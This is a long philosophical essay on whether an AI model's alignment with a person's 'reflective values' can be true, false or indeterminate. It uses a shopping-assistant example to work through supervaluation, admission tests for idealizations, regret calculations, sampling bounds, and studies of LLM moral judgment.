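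*Why Idealize?* (Enoch, 2005) objects that idealizing makes sense only if there is already a right answer to track. This objection also applies to choosing between idealizations. Arthur Ripstein put this more directly, arguing that nobody can choose between them without looking at the results, and that judging the results requires some independent standard. Using people's actual desires instead would avoid the choice, but Enoch thinks the results would be hopeless.

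Sobel replies that one can judge a procedure by how accurately it shows the person her options. That is a reason to exclude any idealization that misinforms Ruth about farms, but not a reason to prefer either of her two educations, because both gave her an accurate picture of the farm. Sobel's ice cream testers can work blind, so that even the designer of the test doesn't know which flavor is winning. Developers should likewise choose the idealizations before finding out whether the system counts as aligned under each one.

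Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which starts from the observation that philosophers who tie value to people's responses rarely let all of those responses count. But Sobel reports that Enoch had already conceded that his argument is no objection to someone who admits to revising the ordinary notion of value. A developer could take this position by presenting "what Ruth would value on reflection" as a useful replacement for a muddled idea and defending each choice in it openly.

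### Letting Ruth choose the procedure

Perhaps Ruth should choose how to idealize herself. If she trusts books more than friendships, that would settle the order of her education without an outside standard.

But Ruth may be as torn about methods as she is about lamb. She might trust books one day and her friends the next. Telling her to resolve this in the best way is, as Carlsmith says of a similar case, like telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best one. It is also unclear why her opinions about methods should have so much authority. Suppose a man wants a co-worker to suffer and also wants to be rid of that desire. Most people would side with the second desire, but the fact that it is a desire about a desire doesn't by itself explain why.

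Carlsmith's most serious complaint about this option is that it doesn't allow people to be wrong about how to reflect. Some people would choose a way of reflecting that locked in their present beliefs within a week. Objecting that they wouldn't choose it if they were better informed is circular, because it relies on their *idealized* attitudes to decide how to idealize those attitudes.

Requiring the idealized person to approve of the process that produced her doesn't help much, because a process that brainwashed Ruth into caring only about paperclips could easily leave her grateful for it. Adding more checks doesn't help either. Ruth's real values could be defined as whatever ten copies of her would conclude after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking each step. Carlsmith responds to this sort of proposal by asking why it doesn't use a hundred copies, and why no one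 checks the work of the copies doing the checking.

Some philosophers would have the actual Ruth survey her idealized selves and choose one to defer to. Although she is less informed than any of them, she can hardly choose badly, because every candidate has already passed the tests for ignorance and confusion. If she would always choose the same one, only that idealization is admissible and the gaps disappear. But if the order in which she reads books and visits farms can change her mind about lamb, the order in which she meets her idealized selves might well change which one she chooses.

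Carlsmith comes to think that people partly create the standard by choosing it. When a friend was upset that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self. If this is right, some of what a developer calls "Ruth's reflective values" doesn't exist until Ruth makes some choices, and the developer shouldn't quietly make them for her.

### Convergence, tolerance and small steps

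The choice of admissible idealizations would matter much less if they all agreed. Carlsmith allows that they might, but he guesses that a person's conclusions would depend a fair amount on where she started. Agreement also wouldn't prove that the conclusion was good. He imagines an idea so seductive that every version of him accepts it on the way to full information, even though it is in some sense wrong. A claim could then be super-true because every admissible idealization had made the same mistake.

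Another response is to tolerate the indeterminacy. There are bald people even though nobody can say exactly who they are, and Carlsmith suggests treating idealized selves similarly. His idealized selves may disagree about a lot, but hardly any of them would want to spend their resources on eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. A comment on *Against utilitarianism* adds that a definition of "bald" shouldn't put two nearly identical heads in different classes, and that if some of a person's better-informed selves recommend one life and some recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for that person.

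This is close to supervaluationism, but Carlsmith is content if most of his idealized selves agree. Supervaluationism requires all of them to agree, so "eating bricks would be a mistake" is not true if even one of them favors eating bricks. Someone who wants to allow disagreement among idealized selves and still call some claims true therefore needs a reason to exclude the one who favors eating bricks.

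Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, prefers to idealize in small steps. A person could start by removing obvious problems, such as having to spend their time fending off catastrophe, and let each slightly improved self decide on the next step, rather than jumping to a galaxy-sized brain. This avoids trusting a mind the person can't understand. Christiano thinks the method loses much of its value once the obvious problems are gone. He also thinks that even the early steps involve value judgments, because they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

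Small steps can also lead in different directions. Ruth might approve of every step toward either of her two conclusions about lamb. And a long series of steps, each of which seems fine to the person taking it, might end somewhere the original Ruth would find appalling, much as removing one grain at a time eventually eliminates a heap of sand. It seems sensible to let the present Ruth consider where a path leads as well as its first step, but if she could veto any result she disliked, idealizing her would have little point.

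### Clear cases

Anyone who makes "bald" precise has to respect the clear cases, which is how we know that drawing the line at 90,000 hairs misuses the word. But an idealization of Ruth's values doesn't have to respect her clear judgments, because one purpose of idealizing them is to correct those judgments. The woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart may have no doubts. If admissible idealizations had to preserve whatever she was sure of, she would still want to marry him under every one of them.

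So a judge can't use the most obvious test, which is to exclude an idealization because it conflicts with the person's present values. If an idealized Ruth says that animals don't matter at all, she may have learned something or the process may have damaged her, and the present Ruth's disagreement alone doesn't show which. With fewer grounds for exclusion, the set of admissible idealizations is likely to be larger than the set of precisifications of an ordinary vague word, so fewer claims will come out true or false.

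A developer could respond by protecting a few judgments. For example, no idealization would be admissible if it approved of torturing people for fun. This would exclude some of the worst candidates, but it makes the protected judgments true by construction. Having put "torture for fun is wrong" in the admission test, the developer can't then announce as a discovery that every admissible idealization of Ruth condemns torture. The method also protects mistakes. Slaveholders were often certain that slavery was acceptable, and if they had protected that judgment, no amount of reflection could have counted against it. If someone protects two judgments that no coherent person could hold together, the set will be empty. (Sobel, for his part, denies that taking results into account always means appealing to an independent standard.)

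It may be better to protect rules about the process of reflection than Ruth's present judgments, which are open to correction. Letting her read both sides of an argument clearly counts as reflection, and hypnotizing her clearly doesn't. A rule against hypnosis leaves her free to reach any conclusion about lamb. This keeps more of the analogy with "bald" than it might seem to, because "what Ruth would value on reflection" still has clear cases, which now come from the word "reflection".

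Rules of this kind don't settle every case. Carlsmith describes a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist may consider the book brainwashing, while a reader it has converted thinks it opened his eyes. One could ask whether the method of persuasion would have worked for any message, as hypnosis might. The novel passes this test because it persuades readers through its particular message. But people's love for their home towns might fail it, since they would love a different town if they had grown up there.

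A third option is to deny that vagueness is the problem. The idealizations may be more like advisers who disagree. In that case, a developer should report that the assistant satisfies one and not the other, without adding that the claim of alignment is "neither true nor false". This view gives up on a single verdict. Alternatively, one idealization may be correct without anyone knowing which, but then something has to make it correct. On either view, a judge still needs to know which idealizations disagree and about what.

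Protecting the process seems the best of these options for most claims. If a developer would refuse to act on an idealization that rejected certain judgments, it may want to add a short list of those judgments as protected. It should then publish the verdict with and without the list, so that readers can see how much the verdict depends on it.

### More than one person

Suppose the assistant also shops for Tom. Every admissible idealization of Tom wants lamb on Sundays and would count an assistant that never buys it as misaligned, while both idealizations of Ruth would accept such an assistant. It is then true that an assistant that never buys lamb is aligned with Ruth's reflective values and false that it is aligned with Tom's. If we put everyone's idealizations into one set, the claim that this assistant is aligned would be neither true nor false, which would make a definite disagreement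 between two people look like vagueness.

Pooling different people's idealizations into one set can also leave fewer claims true or false. A claim is true of the pooled set only if it is true for each person separately, and false only if it is false for each. With millions of people, few claims may meet either condition, except warnings about things that nobody could want.

Standpoint logic, which grew out of work by Brandon Bennett and colleagues on the varying meanings of vague terms, offers a tidier way to say this. A standpoint is a set of precisifications that someone is willing to accept, and the logic has separate expressions for what definitely holds and what possibly holds according to that standpoint. If each person's admissible idealizations form a standpoint, then "according to Ruth's, definitely aligned" and "according to Tom's, definitely not aligned" can both be true. Keeping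 these verdicts separate shows who objects, which a pooled verdict of "neither" would not, and anyone who wants the pooled verdict can still work it out from them.

It may also be worth separating Ruth's standpoints by date. Crazy88 and the co-author use the name "too many voices" for the first of Sobel's 1994 objections, that a person's outlook changes over her life, so the idealized Ruth at thirty may disagree with the idealized Ruth at sixty. They suggest a parliament in which many extrapolated versions of a person vote and trade. A commenter on crazy88's essay argues that there can't be too many voices, only more than the available hardware can model. That may be true for a parliament, which can outvote a few eccentrics, but under a unanimity rule each extra voice could veto. The parliament also needs an admission test because, according to the essay, choosing members at random could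 produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the lives Ruth could lead would drive her mad.

Indexing alignment claims to particular people does not settle whose standpoints matter. The logic allows a developer to report alignment with its customers' values while leaving out everyone else the system affects.

### Stipulating one standard

A developer who has to build a system may want a single idealization rather than a set of admissible ones. In his 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong proposed combining a person's partial and conflicting preferences into a single utility function. The person's own views about how to resolve the conflicts would help shape the result, and the designers would decide whatever those views didn't settle.

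With one utility function, every alignment claim is true or false, and engineers have a definite target. This is an advantage because a system can't optimize for a truth-value gap. But the gaps disappear because a designer chose how to weight Ruth's preferences, and another designer could have weighted them differently and got a different answer about lamb. The developer can reasonably say that the assistant is aligned with *this synthesis* of Ruth's preferences. To say that it is aligned with what she would value on reflection, the developer would need to show that other defensible syntheses give the same verdict, which requires deciding which syntheses are defensible.

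### A checklist

The tests below are a proposal, based on the arguments above, for deciding whether to admit a candidate idealization. All of them depend on value judgments. The developer should state its answers before anyone works out whether the system would count as aligned under each candidate.

| Test | Exclude the candidate if | Value judgment involved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The process replaces the person's values and doesn't start from them | How much of her present self the standard has to inherit |
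| Accuracy | Its conclusions depend on false beliefs or a misleading picture of the options | The truth matters here even if she would rather not know it |
| Intelligibility | Neither she nor anyone she trusts could follow how she got from one stage to the next | A standard she can understand is better than one that may be wiser but is alien to her |
| Persuasion | The method would have persuaded her of almost anything | Which influences that don't depend on their content, such as affection, are acceptable anyway |
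| Independent approval | Only the person whom the process produces approves of it | Whose approval counts, and how much say her present self has |
| Stopping point | A little more of the same reflection would probably reverse the conclusion | How much stability is enough |
| Equal treatment | The developer has rejected a similar candidate and can't say what the difference is | Which differences, such as the order of books and farm visits, are irrelevant |
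| Protected judgments | It rejects something on a short published list | These judgments deserve more trust than any reflection that would overturn them |

Both of Ruth's educations pass the accuracy test and probably pass the starting point, intelligibility and persuasion tests. If the developer admits the one that begins on the farm, equal treatment requires it to admit the other or explain why the farm should come first. In a third candidate, a lamb marketing board keeps Ruth awake for a week and repeats its slogans to her. This candidate fails the persuasion test because the same methods could have made her a vegetarian.

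The stopping-point test is the hardest to apply, because nobody knows how another year would change either Ruth. When a test gives no clear answer, it is better to record the candidate as doubtful than to force a decision. It is then worth checking whether including the candidate changes the verdict.

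## Working out a verdict, with numbers

This case and its numbers are invented. A developer has admitted three idealizations of Ruth's values. The first gives her full information (i1), the second gives her a long period of calm reflection (i2), and the third lets several copies of her deliberate until they settle on an answer (i3). The developer can give the grocery assistant one of four policies. Under P it buys lamb a few times a year, under Q it buys lamb every week, under R it never buys lamb, and under W it does nothing.

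On each idealization, doing nothing scores 0 and the best of the four policies scores 100. The developer has announced a tolerance of 10 points. The table gives each policy's score, with its shortfall from the best policy in brackets.

| | P | Q | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i1, full information | 95 (5) | 100 (0) | 60 (40) | 0 (100) |
| i2, calm reflection | 92 (8) | 70 (30) | 100 (0) | 0 (100) |
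| i3, deliberation among copies | 100 (0) | 88 (12) | 95 (5) | 0 (100) |
| Smallest shortfall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Largest shortfall | 8 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| "It is aligned" | true | neither | neither | false |

P is aligned on all three idealizations, so the claim that it is aligned is super-true, even though P is the best policy only on i3. The fully informed Ruth would prefer Q and the calm Ruth would prefer R, but neither loses much by accepting P. Q is aligned only under full information, and R is aligned on the other two idealizations, so "Q is aligned" and "R is aligned" each fall into a truth-value gap. W is aligned on none of the three, so the claim that it is aligned is super-false.

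The verdict at any tolerance depends only on the smallest and largest shortfalls. The claim is true if the tolerance is at least the largest shortfall, false if it is below the smallest, and neither true nor false otherwise. If a developer publishes both numbers, readers can apply their own tolerance.

### Changing one thing at a time

With a tolerance of 5, P's shortfall of 8 under calm reflection is too large, so the claim that P is aligned is neither true nor false, and none of the four policies counts as aligned. With a tolerance of 30, both P and Q would count as aligned, although the calm Ruth would lose almost a third of the possible benefit under Q.

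The lowest tolerance that any of the four policies can meet is 8, and P is the policy that meets it. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call the shortfall "regret" and look for the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is P. A lottery that picks R about 7% of the time and P otherwise would do slightly better, with a largest expected shortfall of about 7.4. If a developer announces a tolerance lower than any available option can meet, switching to another existing policy won't make its claim true.

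Suppose the tolerance stays at 10 and we add a fourth idealization, i4, the values Ruth would have after years in an experience machine, a device that gives its user whatever experiences she likes. The four policies score 85, 100, 80 and 0 on i4. P's shortfall is 15, so the claim that P is aligned becomes a gap again. It is disputable whether i4 is admissible. One could object that the machine gives Ruth a misleading picture of the world, or reply that she knows it is a machine and has learned more about pleasure than anyone else. The developer should report that P is aligned on the three undisputed idealizations but not on i4. Raising the tolerance to 15 after seeing the score would restore the verdict but make the tolerance nearly meaningless.

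The verdict also depends on which policies are available, so an alignment claim of this kind needs a date. Suppose a competitor releases an assistant that scores 103 on the calm Ruth's existing scale. P's shortfall there rises from 8 to 11, and a claim that was true becomes neither true nor false, even though P hasn't changed. Removing a policy can reduce a system's shortfall. If P did not exist, the best policy on i3 would be R with 95, and Q's shortfall there would drop from 12 to 7.

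Measurement error is a different problem. P passes under calm reflection by only 2 points. If each score could be off by 3, the shortfall, which is the difference between two scores, could be off by 6, so P's true shortfall could be anywhere from 2 to 14. A judge then doesn't know whether the claim is true or a gap, but this is ordinary ignorance, which better measurement might remove.

### Averages and counts

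Supervaluation gives Q and R the same status, so it doesn't help someone choose between them. Two simpler rules do rank them, but in opposite orders.

| | P | Q | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, equal weights | 95.7 | 86 | 85 | 0 |
| Idealizations passed | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Counting failures ignores their size. Q misses the tolerance on i3 by 2 points and R misses it on i1 by 30, yet each counts as one failure. The average takes size into account, but Q's one-point lead depends on the weights. Doubling the weight on calm reflection would put R ahead, at almost 89 to Q's 82.

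P ranks first under both rules, but a policy that isn't truly aligned can also have the highest average. A fifth policy that scored 100, 100 and 88 would average 96, slightly more than P, but it would fail on i3 and so wouldn't be aligned on every admissible idealization. It might still be a reasonable choice if the developer wanted to pick one policy and could accept disappointing the copies a little.

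### Infinitely many idealizations

Three idealizations are easy to check one by one. But if it is legitimate to give all the weight to either Ruth's fully informed judgment or her calm judgment, it may also be legitimate to give them 70% and 30%, or to use any of the infinitely many other splits.

A mixture gives each idealization i a weight w_i, where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1, and scores every policy by the weighted average of its scores. The shortfall of system s on the mixture is

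L_w(s) = max_p Σ_i w_i [U_i(p) − U_i(s)].

This shortfall is convex in the weights, meaning that its value at a blend of two points is at most the same blend of its values at those points. To prove this, let u and v be two sets of weights, blended in proportions t and 1 − t, and let p be the best policy on the blend. The lead of p over s on the blend is t times its lead on u plus (1 − t) times its lead on v. Its lead on u is at most L_u(s), the lead of the best policy on u, and its lead on v is likewise at most L_v(s). So the shortfall on the blend is at most t·L_u(s) + (1 − t)·L_v(s).

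Repeating the step for any number of idealizations gives L_w(s) ≤ Σ_i w_i L_i(s). If every L_i(s) is at most ε, so is this weighted average. A system aligned on each of the original idealizations is therefore aligned on all their mixtures, and the judge only needs to check the originals. For an even mixture of full information and calm reflection, P's shortfall is at most 6.5, the average of 5 and 8. Its actual shortfall is 0, since P scores 93.5 on that mixture, compared with 85 for Q and 80 for R.

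Regan and Boutilier use the same fact. They study cases in which the feasible reward functions fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid that may have many dimensions, and only its corners matter for the largest regret. There may be too many corners to list. If twenty features of Ruth's values can each lie anywhere between a lower and an upper limit, the solid has more than a million corners. So they start with a few reward functions and find the policy whose largest regret on those is smallest. They then search for the feasible reward function on which this policy has the most regret, add it to the list, and repeat until the search finds no larger regret.

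A judge assessing a finished system needs only the search. An exact search takes a lot of computation, and the less demanding approximation that Regan and Boutilier tried can underestimate the largest regret but never overstate it. The approximation can therefore show that a system fails somewhere, but it cannot rule out failure.

The convexity result applies only to mixtures. Suppose the family consists of every length of stay on the sheep farm from one month to twelve. Ruth's values after six months needn't be an average of her values after one month and after twelve, since she might come to dislike farming in the spring and like it again by the autumn. A judge who checked only the shortest and longest stays therefore couldn't infer anything about the stays in between.

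### Extremes can't establish falsity

A system that fails on every extreme idealization can still be aligned on some mixtures of them, so the same argument does not work in reverse. For example, suppose policy X scores 100 on one idealization and 0 on another, Y scores 0 and 100, and Z scores 80 on both. With a tolerance of 10, Z fails on both idealizations because it falls 20 short of the best policy each time. But on an even mixture X and Y score only 50, so Z is the best policy available, with 80. Z is aligned on every mixture that gives each idealization at least a tenth of the weight.

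"Z is aligned" is super-false if only the two extremes are admissible, but neither super-true nor super-false if their mixtures are admissible too. So a critic who wants to call Z misaligned has to argue that a Ruth who gives weight to both views is not a legitimate standard. That might be plausible when the views are principles that don't come in degrees, but it seems much less plausible when they differ about how to balance cost against taste.

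To establish super-falsity for all mixtures, it is enough to find one policy that beats the system by more than the tolerance on every extreme idealization. P beats W by at least 92 points on i1, i2 and i3, so it beats W by at least 92 on any mixture of them. No such policy exists for Z, because X and Y each lose to it on one of the two idealizations. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, with finitely many policies and idealizations, a system fails on every mixture exactly when some policy or lottery over policies beats it by more than the tolerance on every extreme idealization. Tossing a coin between X and Y gives an expected score of 50 on both idealizations, which does not beat Z by more than the tolerance.

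*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) divides the space of feasible reward functions into regions, in each of which a particular policy is best. In the example, Z is best wherever each idealization has at least a fifth of the weight, and X and Y are each best at one of the two ends. The algorithm starts in one region and crosses each boundary into the next until it has found every policy that is best somewhere. If the system being assessed is among them, the claim that it is aligned can't be super-false. The running time grows in proportion to the number of these policies, which can be very large.

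### What a sample can establish

When the family is too large or too irregular for these methods, a judge can draw idealizations at random, perhaps by varying what Ruth reads, whom she meets and in what order. Suppose 300 independent draws produce no failure. If a share f of the family fails, the chance of drawing no failure in 300 tries is (1 − f)^300. This is about 4.9% for f = 1% and lower for any larger f, so the judge can say with 95% confidence that the failing share is below about 1%.

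Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws, and no number of draws brings it to zero, so sampling can't show that the claim is true. But it can show that a claim is a gap in as few as two draws, because one failure proves that the claim isn't true and one pass proves that it isn't false.

Random draws can also miss a failure that a direct check would find. If the judge admits every mixture of i1, i2, i3 and the experience machine, P fails only where Q leads it by more than 10 points. That region is a small pyramid at the machine's corner, reaching halfway along one edge, 5/37 of the way along another and 5/27 along the third. Multiplying these fractions gives its share of the whole volume, about 1.25%. If the judge draws the weights uniformly, a hundred draws will miss the region about 28% of the time, while checking the four corners finds it immediately.

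Duffey suggests, among other statistical tools for his simulations, the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. For 0 failures in 300, the usual two-sided 95% version has an upper limit of about 1.2%. That suits a claim such as "the assistant fails on fewer than 2% of idealizations". But the share of failures depends on how the idealizations are drawn. If most of the reading lists in the hat are about farming, the sample provides a lot of evidence about farm-minded Ruths and little about the others.

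### Evidence when nobody can run an idealization

All of this takes the scores as given. Nobody can actually give Ruth full information or make copies of her, so every score has to come from an argument or from a stand-in for the real procedure.

A dominance argument needs no scores for particular idealizations. *Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles, 2007) discusses a university department that must weigh research against teaching when hiring. If one candidate is better at both, the weights don't matter. Piggins and Salles compare supervaluation with the economist Amartya Sen's method for judging inequality, which counts one distribution as more unequal than another only if it is more unequal on every relevant measure. Sen also used a range of weights where exact ones were unavailable. Suppose every admissible idealization of Ruth cares only about cost and animal welfare and gives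 welfare between 30% and 60% of the weight. An assistant that is 10 points better than another on cost and 5 points worse on welfare is better under every idealization, by 1 point when welfare gets 60% of the weight and by more otherwise. If it is 8 points worse on welfare, which assistant is better depends on the idealization.

Dominance arguments are more useful for showing that an assistant is misaligned than for showing that it is aligned. To show that an assistant is misaligned on every idealization, a critic needs one alternative that is clearly better on all of them. An assistant that sometimes empties Ruth's bank account is worse than the same assistant without that fault, and we can see this without knowing what she would think about lamb. The critic still has to argue that the difference exceeds the tolerance. To show that an assistant is aligned, the developer has to show that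 no alternative is much better on any idealization, and it is hard to see how to do that without knowing what values each idealization includes.

Even the most natural dominance arguments may have exceptions. *Position* (2026), a paper about what AI systems should aim at, argues that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help achieve almost any set of goals. It concedes that idealized values might not include honesty, since idealized people might endorse some benevolent deception. It therefore treats honesty as a limit that even idealized wishes cannot override. A developer who did the same would add honesty to its list of protected judgments.

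The other source of evidence is experiments that compare one way of reflecting with another. The closest one with human subjects appears to be *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026). It assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes watching an irrelevant video, reflecting in writing, or reflecting with a chatbot that asked questions without arguing for a view. Everyone then discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. People moved by similar amounts overall, averaging 0.79 points on a seven-point scale in the video group, 0.76 in the writing group and 0.73 in the chatbot group, and the direction of movement didn't differ between conditions. But chatbot users moved more before the discussion (0.42 points, against 0.30 for writers and 0.24 for the video group), and the video group moved more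 than the chatbot users during it.

That is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that different procedures converge, but it is weak evidence about any one person, because nobody went through two procedures. If 60% of one group and 60% of another end up supporting a policy, everyone might have reached the same view under either procedure, or as many as 80% of people might have switched sides under the other one, with the switches canceling out. Li and colleagues also ended every condition with the same kind of discussion, which may have brought the groups together. Participants thought about Medicaid for only a few minutes, so they were far from fully informed.

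Researchers can run far more comparisons with language models, though the subjects are then models rather than people. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off and on, a rough analogue of snap judgment and reflection. Between 1% and 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The models disagreed on 21 scenarios with reasoning off, and on those, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with reasoning on. Some of that rise may be an artifact, because Madur chose these scenarios for their disagreement with reasoning off, and cases chosen for being extreme tend to look less extreme when measured again. The confidence interval for the improvement on his main measure of agreement also includes zero.

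Other comparisons found larger differences. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared conditions quite close to i2 and i3. Six models judged moral dilemmas alone, and then in groups of two or three copies that talked for six rounds. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help several, the groups rated the harm as more acceptable, with about 1.8 times the odds of a higher rating. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect. If people's copies behaved like this, deliberation among copies would lead to more acceptance of such direct harm than calm reflection would.

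The order of speaking can also matter. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models debate who was to blame in 1,000 personal disputes from Reddit, chosen because commenters disagreed about them. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took turns, the debate ended in agreement after one round nearly 90% of the time if Claude went first and about 40% if GPT-4.1 did. When they answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only about 3% of disputes. These are old models, and the researchers ran each experiment once, which matters because answers can vary between runs. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), the same two researchers report that models gave a different answer 4–13% of the time when asked the same question again. Madur's flip rates of 1–9% may not be much more than this noise,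 although he used different models and scenarios.

Even if two simulated procedures agree, both could be wrong about people. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this against a real 2017 deliberation in South Korea on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they built 498 simulated citizens from real survey records. In one condition the simulated citizens debated in groups of six, and in the other each saw only its own earlier statements. The two conditions ended within 9 percentage points of each other for every model. But every simulated debate ended with a majority against finishing the reactors, while support on the real panel, among those who took a side, was 59.3% before the final session and 59.2% after it.

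In a separate survey, Jang and colleagues found that two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of answers 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people. Three hundred simulated Ruths might therefore vary far less than three hundred real idealizations would, and the 1% bound would apply only to the simulated ones.

Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments, not to predict what people will conclude. A judge could use simulated Ruths in the same way. If one of them produces an argument against buying lamb that nobody had thought of, the judge can show it to the real Ruth and ask what she thinks of it.

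## When an alignment claim is neither true nor false

Policy Q, which has Ruth's assistant buy lamb every week, is aligned under full information but not under the other two idealizations, so the claim that it is aligned is neither true nor false (a truth-value gap). Nobody has the scores for a real system, so a judge usually has only inconclusive evidence, and a truth-value gap is just one possible reason for that.

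### Ignorance, misalignment and parity

*Indeterminate Oughts* (Robert Williams, 2017) adapts a case about a promise to show how indeterminacy differs from ignorance. At a party, you said something to Mary about voting for her in an election. In one version, you can't remember whether you promised. In the other, you remember every word, but your words were ambiguous and you were drunk enough that it is unclear whether they bound you. If you have forgotten, you can look for evidence and hope for a particular answer, but this seems pointless if you already know all the facts and they don't settle whether you promised.

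To tell a gap from ignorance, a judge can ask whether the question would still be open if she knew exactly how the assistant behaves and what each admissible idealization recommends. If it would, there is a gap, and more testing won't close it. (Epistemicists would call this ignorance too, but they don't think that testing would cure it either.)

An assistant is misaligned if it passes on no admissible idealization, and it falls into a gap if it passes on some but not all. A gap can involve a larger loss than misalignment does. With a tolerance of 10 points, an assistant with shortfalls of 11, 11 and 11 is misaligned, although no version of Ruth loses much. If the shortfalls are 0, 0 and 90, one version of her loses nearly everything, but the assistant only falls into a gap.

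A third possibility is that a single idealization regards neither of two options as better, but doesn't regard them as equally good either. Suppose the calm Ruth can't rank an assistant that buys tastier food against one that is kinder to animals. If they were equally good, taking a penny off one assistant's grocery bill would make it the better one. But she would probably still be torn. The philosopher Chang, whose work on such cases Williams discusses, thinks the two options stand in a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls being on a par.

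The question to ask here is whether the conflict is between idealizations or within one. If two policies are on a par for the calm Ruth, she has a definite view, which is that neither is better. Each is then aligned on that idealization unless some other policy beats it by more than the tolerance. (The shortfall formula can't represent parity, because it gives every policy a number and one can always compare two numbers.)

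John Broome thinks these cases involve vagueness. Piggins and Salles explain the dispute using his example of a row of churches, each slightly more impressive than the last, from a plain chapel to St Peter's in Rome. The chapel is less impressive than Stonehenge, and St Peter's is more impressive. For some churches in between, such as Salisbury Cathedral, there seems to be no answer to whether they are more impressive than Stonehenge. None of these can be exactly as impressive as Stonehenge, because then every church after it in the row would be more impressive than Stonehenge and every church before it less, leaving no unclear range.

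Chang starts with a church that is clearly less impressive than Stonehenge, and therefore comparable with it, and imagines improving the church in tiny steps until it is unclear how the two compare. She thinks that no tiny improvement could make two comparable things incomparable. She concludes that the improved churches are still comparable with Stonehenge and, since none is better, worse or equal, must be on a par with it. This resembles the argument that removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. If "comparable with Stonehenge" is vague, Chang's argument fails for the same reason. She doesn't think it is vague, but she admits that her argument isn't decisive.

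Broome relies on a different principle. If it is false that Stonehenge is more impressive than a certain church, and not false that the church is more impressive than Stonehenge, then the church is more impressive. Suppose both comparisons were false throughout the unclear range. The upper end of the range presumably has no sharp edge, so for some church there, "more impressive than Stonehenge" would be neither true nor false. But it would still be false that Stonehenge was more impressive than this church, so by Broome's principle the church would be more impressive, which contradicts the comparison being neither true nor false. Broome concludes that the comparisons are neither true nor false throughout the range. Carlson rejects the principle.

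The dispute between Chang and Broome can change whether a system counts as aligned. Suppose there is only one admissible idealization, and it leaves open how much animal welfare should count against taste. At one end of the reasonable range of trade-offs, the first assistant is 20 points better than the second, and at the other end it is 20 points worse. With a tolerance of 10, Chang could say that both are aligned, since neither is better. On Broome's view, each is aligned on some ways of fixing the trade-off but not on others, so it is neither true nor false that either one is aligned. Formal models don't settle who is right. Włodek Rabinowicz represents parity by a set of preference rankings that disagree about which option comes first, and a supervaluationist could use the same set to represent vagueness. A developer whose verdict depends on such a case should say which view it has taken.

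### Two meanings of "not aligned"

"W is not aligned" is true only if W fails on every admissible idealization. "W is not *determinately* aligned" is a weaker claim. "Determinately" means "on every admissible idealization", so this claim is true if W fails on even one. The table shows both negations for three of the policies, with "misaligned" meaning "not aligned".

| | P | Q | W |
|---|---|---|---|
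| "It is aligned" | true | neither | false |
| "It is not aligned" | false | neither | true |
| "It is not determinately aligned" | false | true | true |
| "It is not determinately misaligned" | true | true | false |

Confusing the two can make a report very misleading. Suppose an auditor assesses 100 assistants and finds that 40 are aligned on every admissible idealization, 10 on none and 50 on some but not others. A newspaper could report that 60 are "not aligned", while a trade association could report that only 10 are. The newspaper's readers may think that 60 assistants would fail every version of their users. If Ruth replaced Q with R because of that headline, she would be no closer to having a truly aligned assistant, and the fully informed Ruth would lose 40 points.

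People handle these negations well enough in conversation. Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, observe that someone might say that five piled stones are not a heap, and not *not* a heap either. The speaker may just be rejecting both descriptions. A listener who can see the stones won't be misled, but someone reading a one-line summary of an audit might be. Even "not aligned on every idealization" is ambiguous, so "fails on at least one" or "fails on all" is safer.

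Rules about releasing systems need the same care. Williams imagines a bower bird that values an outcome by the number of blue objects in it. The bird can create one blue object by pecking right or two borderline blue objects by pecking left. If the rule is to count the objects that are blue, it is indeterminate whether pecking left adds two or none. If the rule is to count the objects for which it is *true* that they are blue, someone who believes in truth-value gaps will count none on the left, so the bird should peck right. The two rules would be equivalent if there were no truth-value gaps.

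A regulator could say "release a system only if it is aligned" or "release a system only if it is true that it is aligned". If the claim that Q is aligned is neither true nor false, the second rule clearly forbids releasing Q, but it is indeterminate whether releasing Q would break the first.

### Truth-value gaps and the meaning of "true"

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The same seems to go for any sentence, and Timothy Williamson, the epistemicist, has argued that truth-value gaps conflict with this principle. Williams sets out a short proof. Applied to Q, it runs as follows:

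1. Because of the gap, "Q is aligned" is not true. By the principle, Q is therefore not aligned.
2. Because of the gap, "Q is not aligned" is not true either. By the principle, it is therefore not the case that Q is not aligned.

The two conclusions contradict each other. People who believe in truth-value gaps usually respond by giving up the principle. For Q, the principle fails on the full-information idealization, where Q is aligned but "Q is aligned" is not true. That sentence is true only if Q is aligned on all three idealizations.

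Braun and Sider think this is a serious problem. Supervaluationists count it as an advantage that their view preserves sentences that seem true by definition, such as "anyone with fewer hairs than a bald man is bald". The principle about truth seems just as much a matter of definition, but their view doesn't preserve it.

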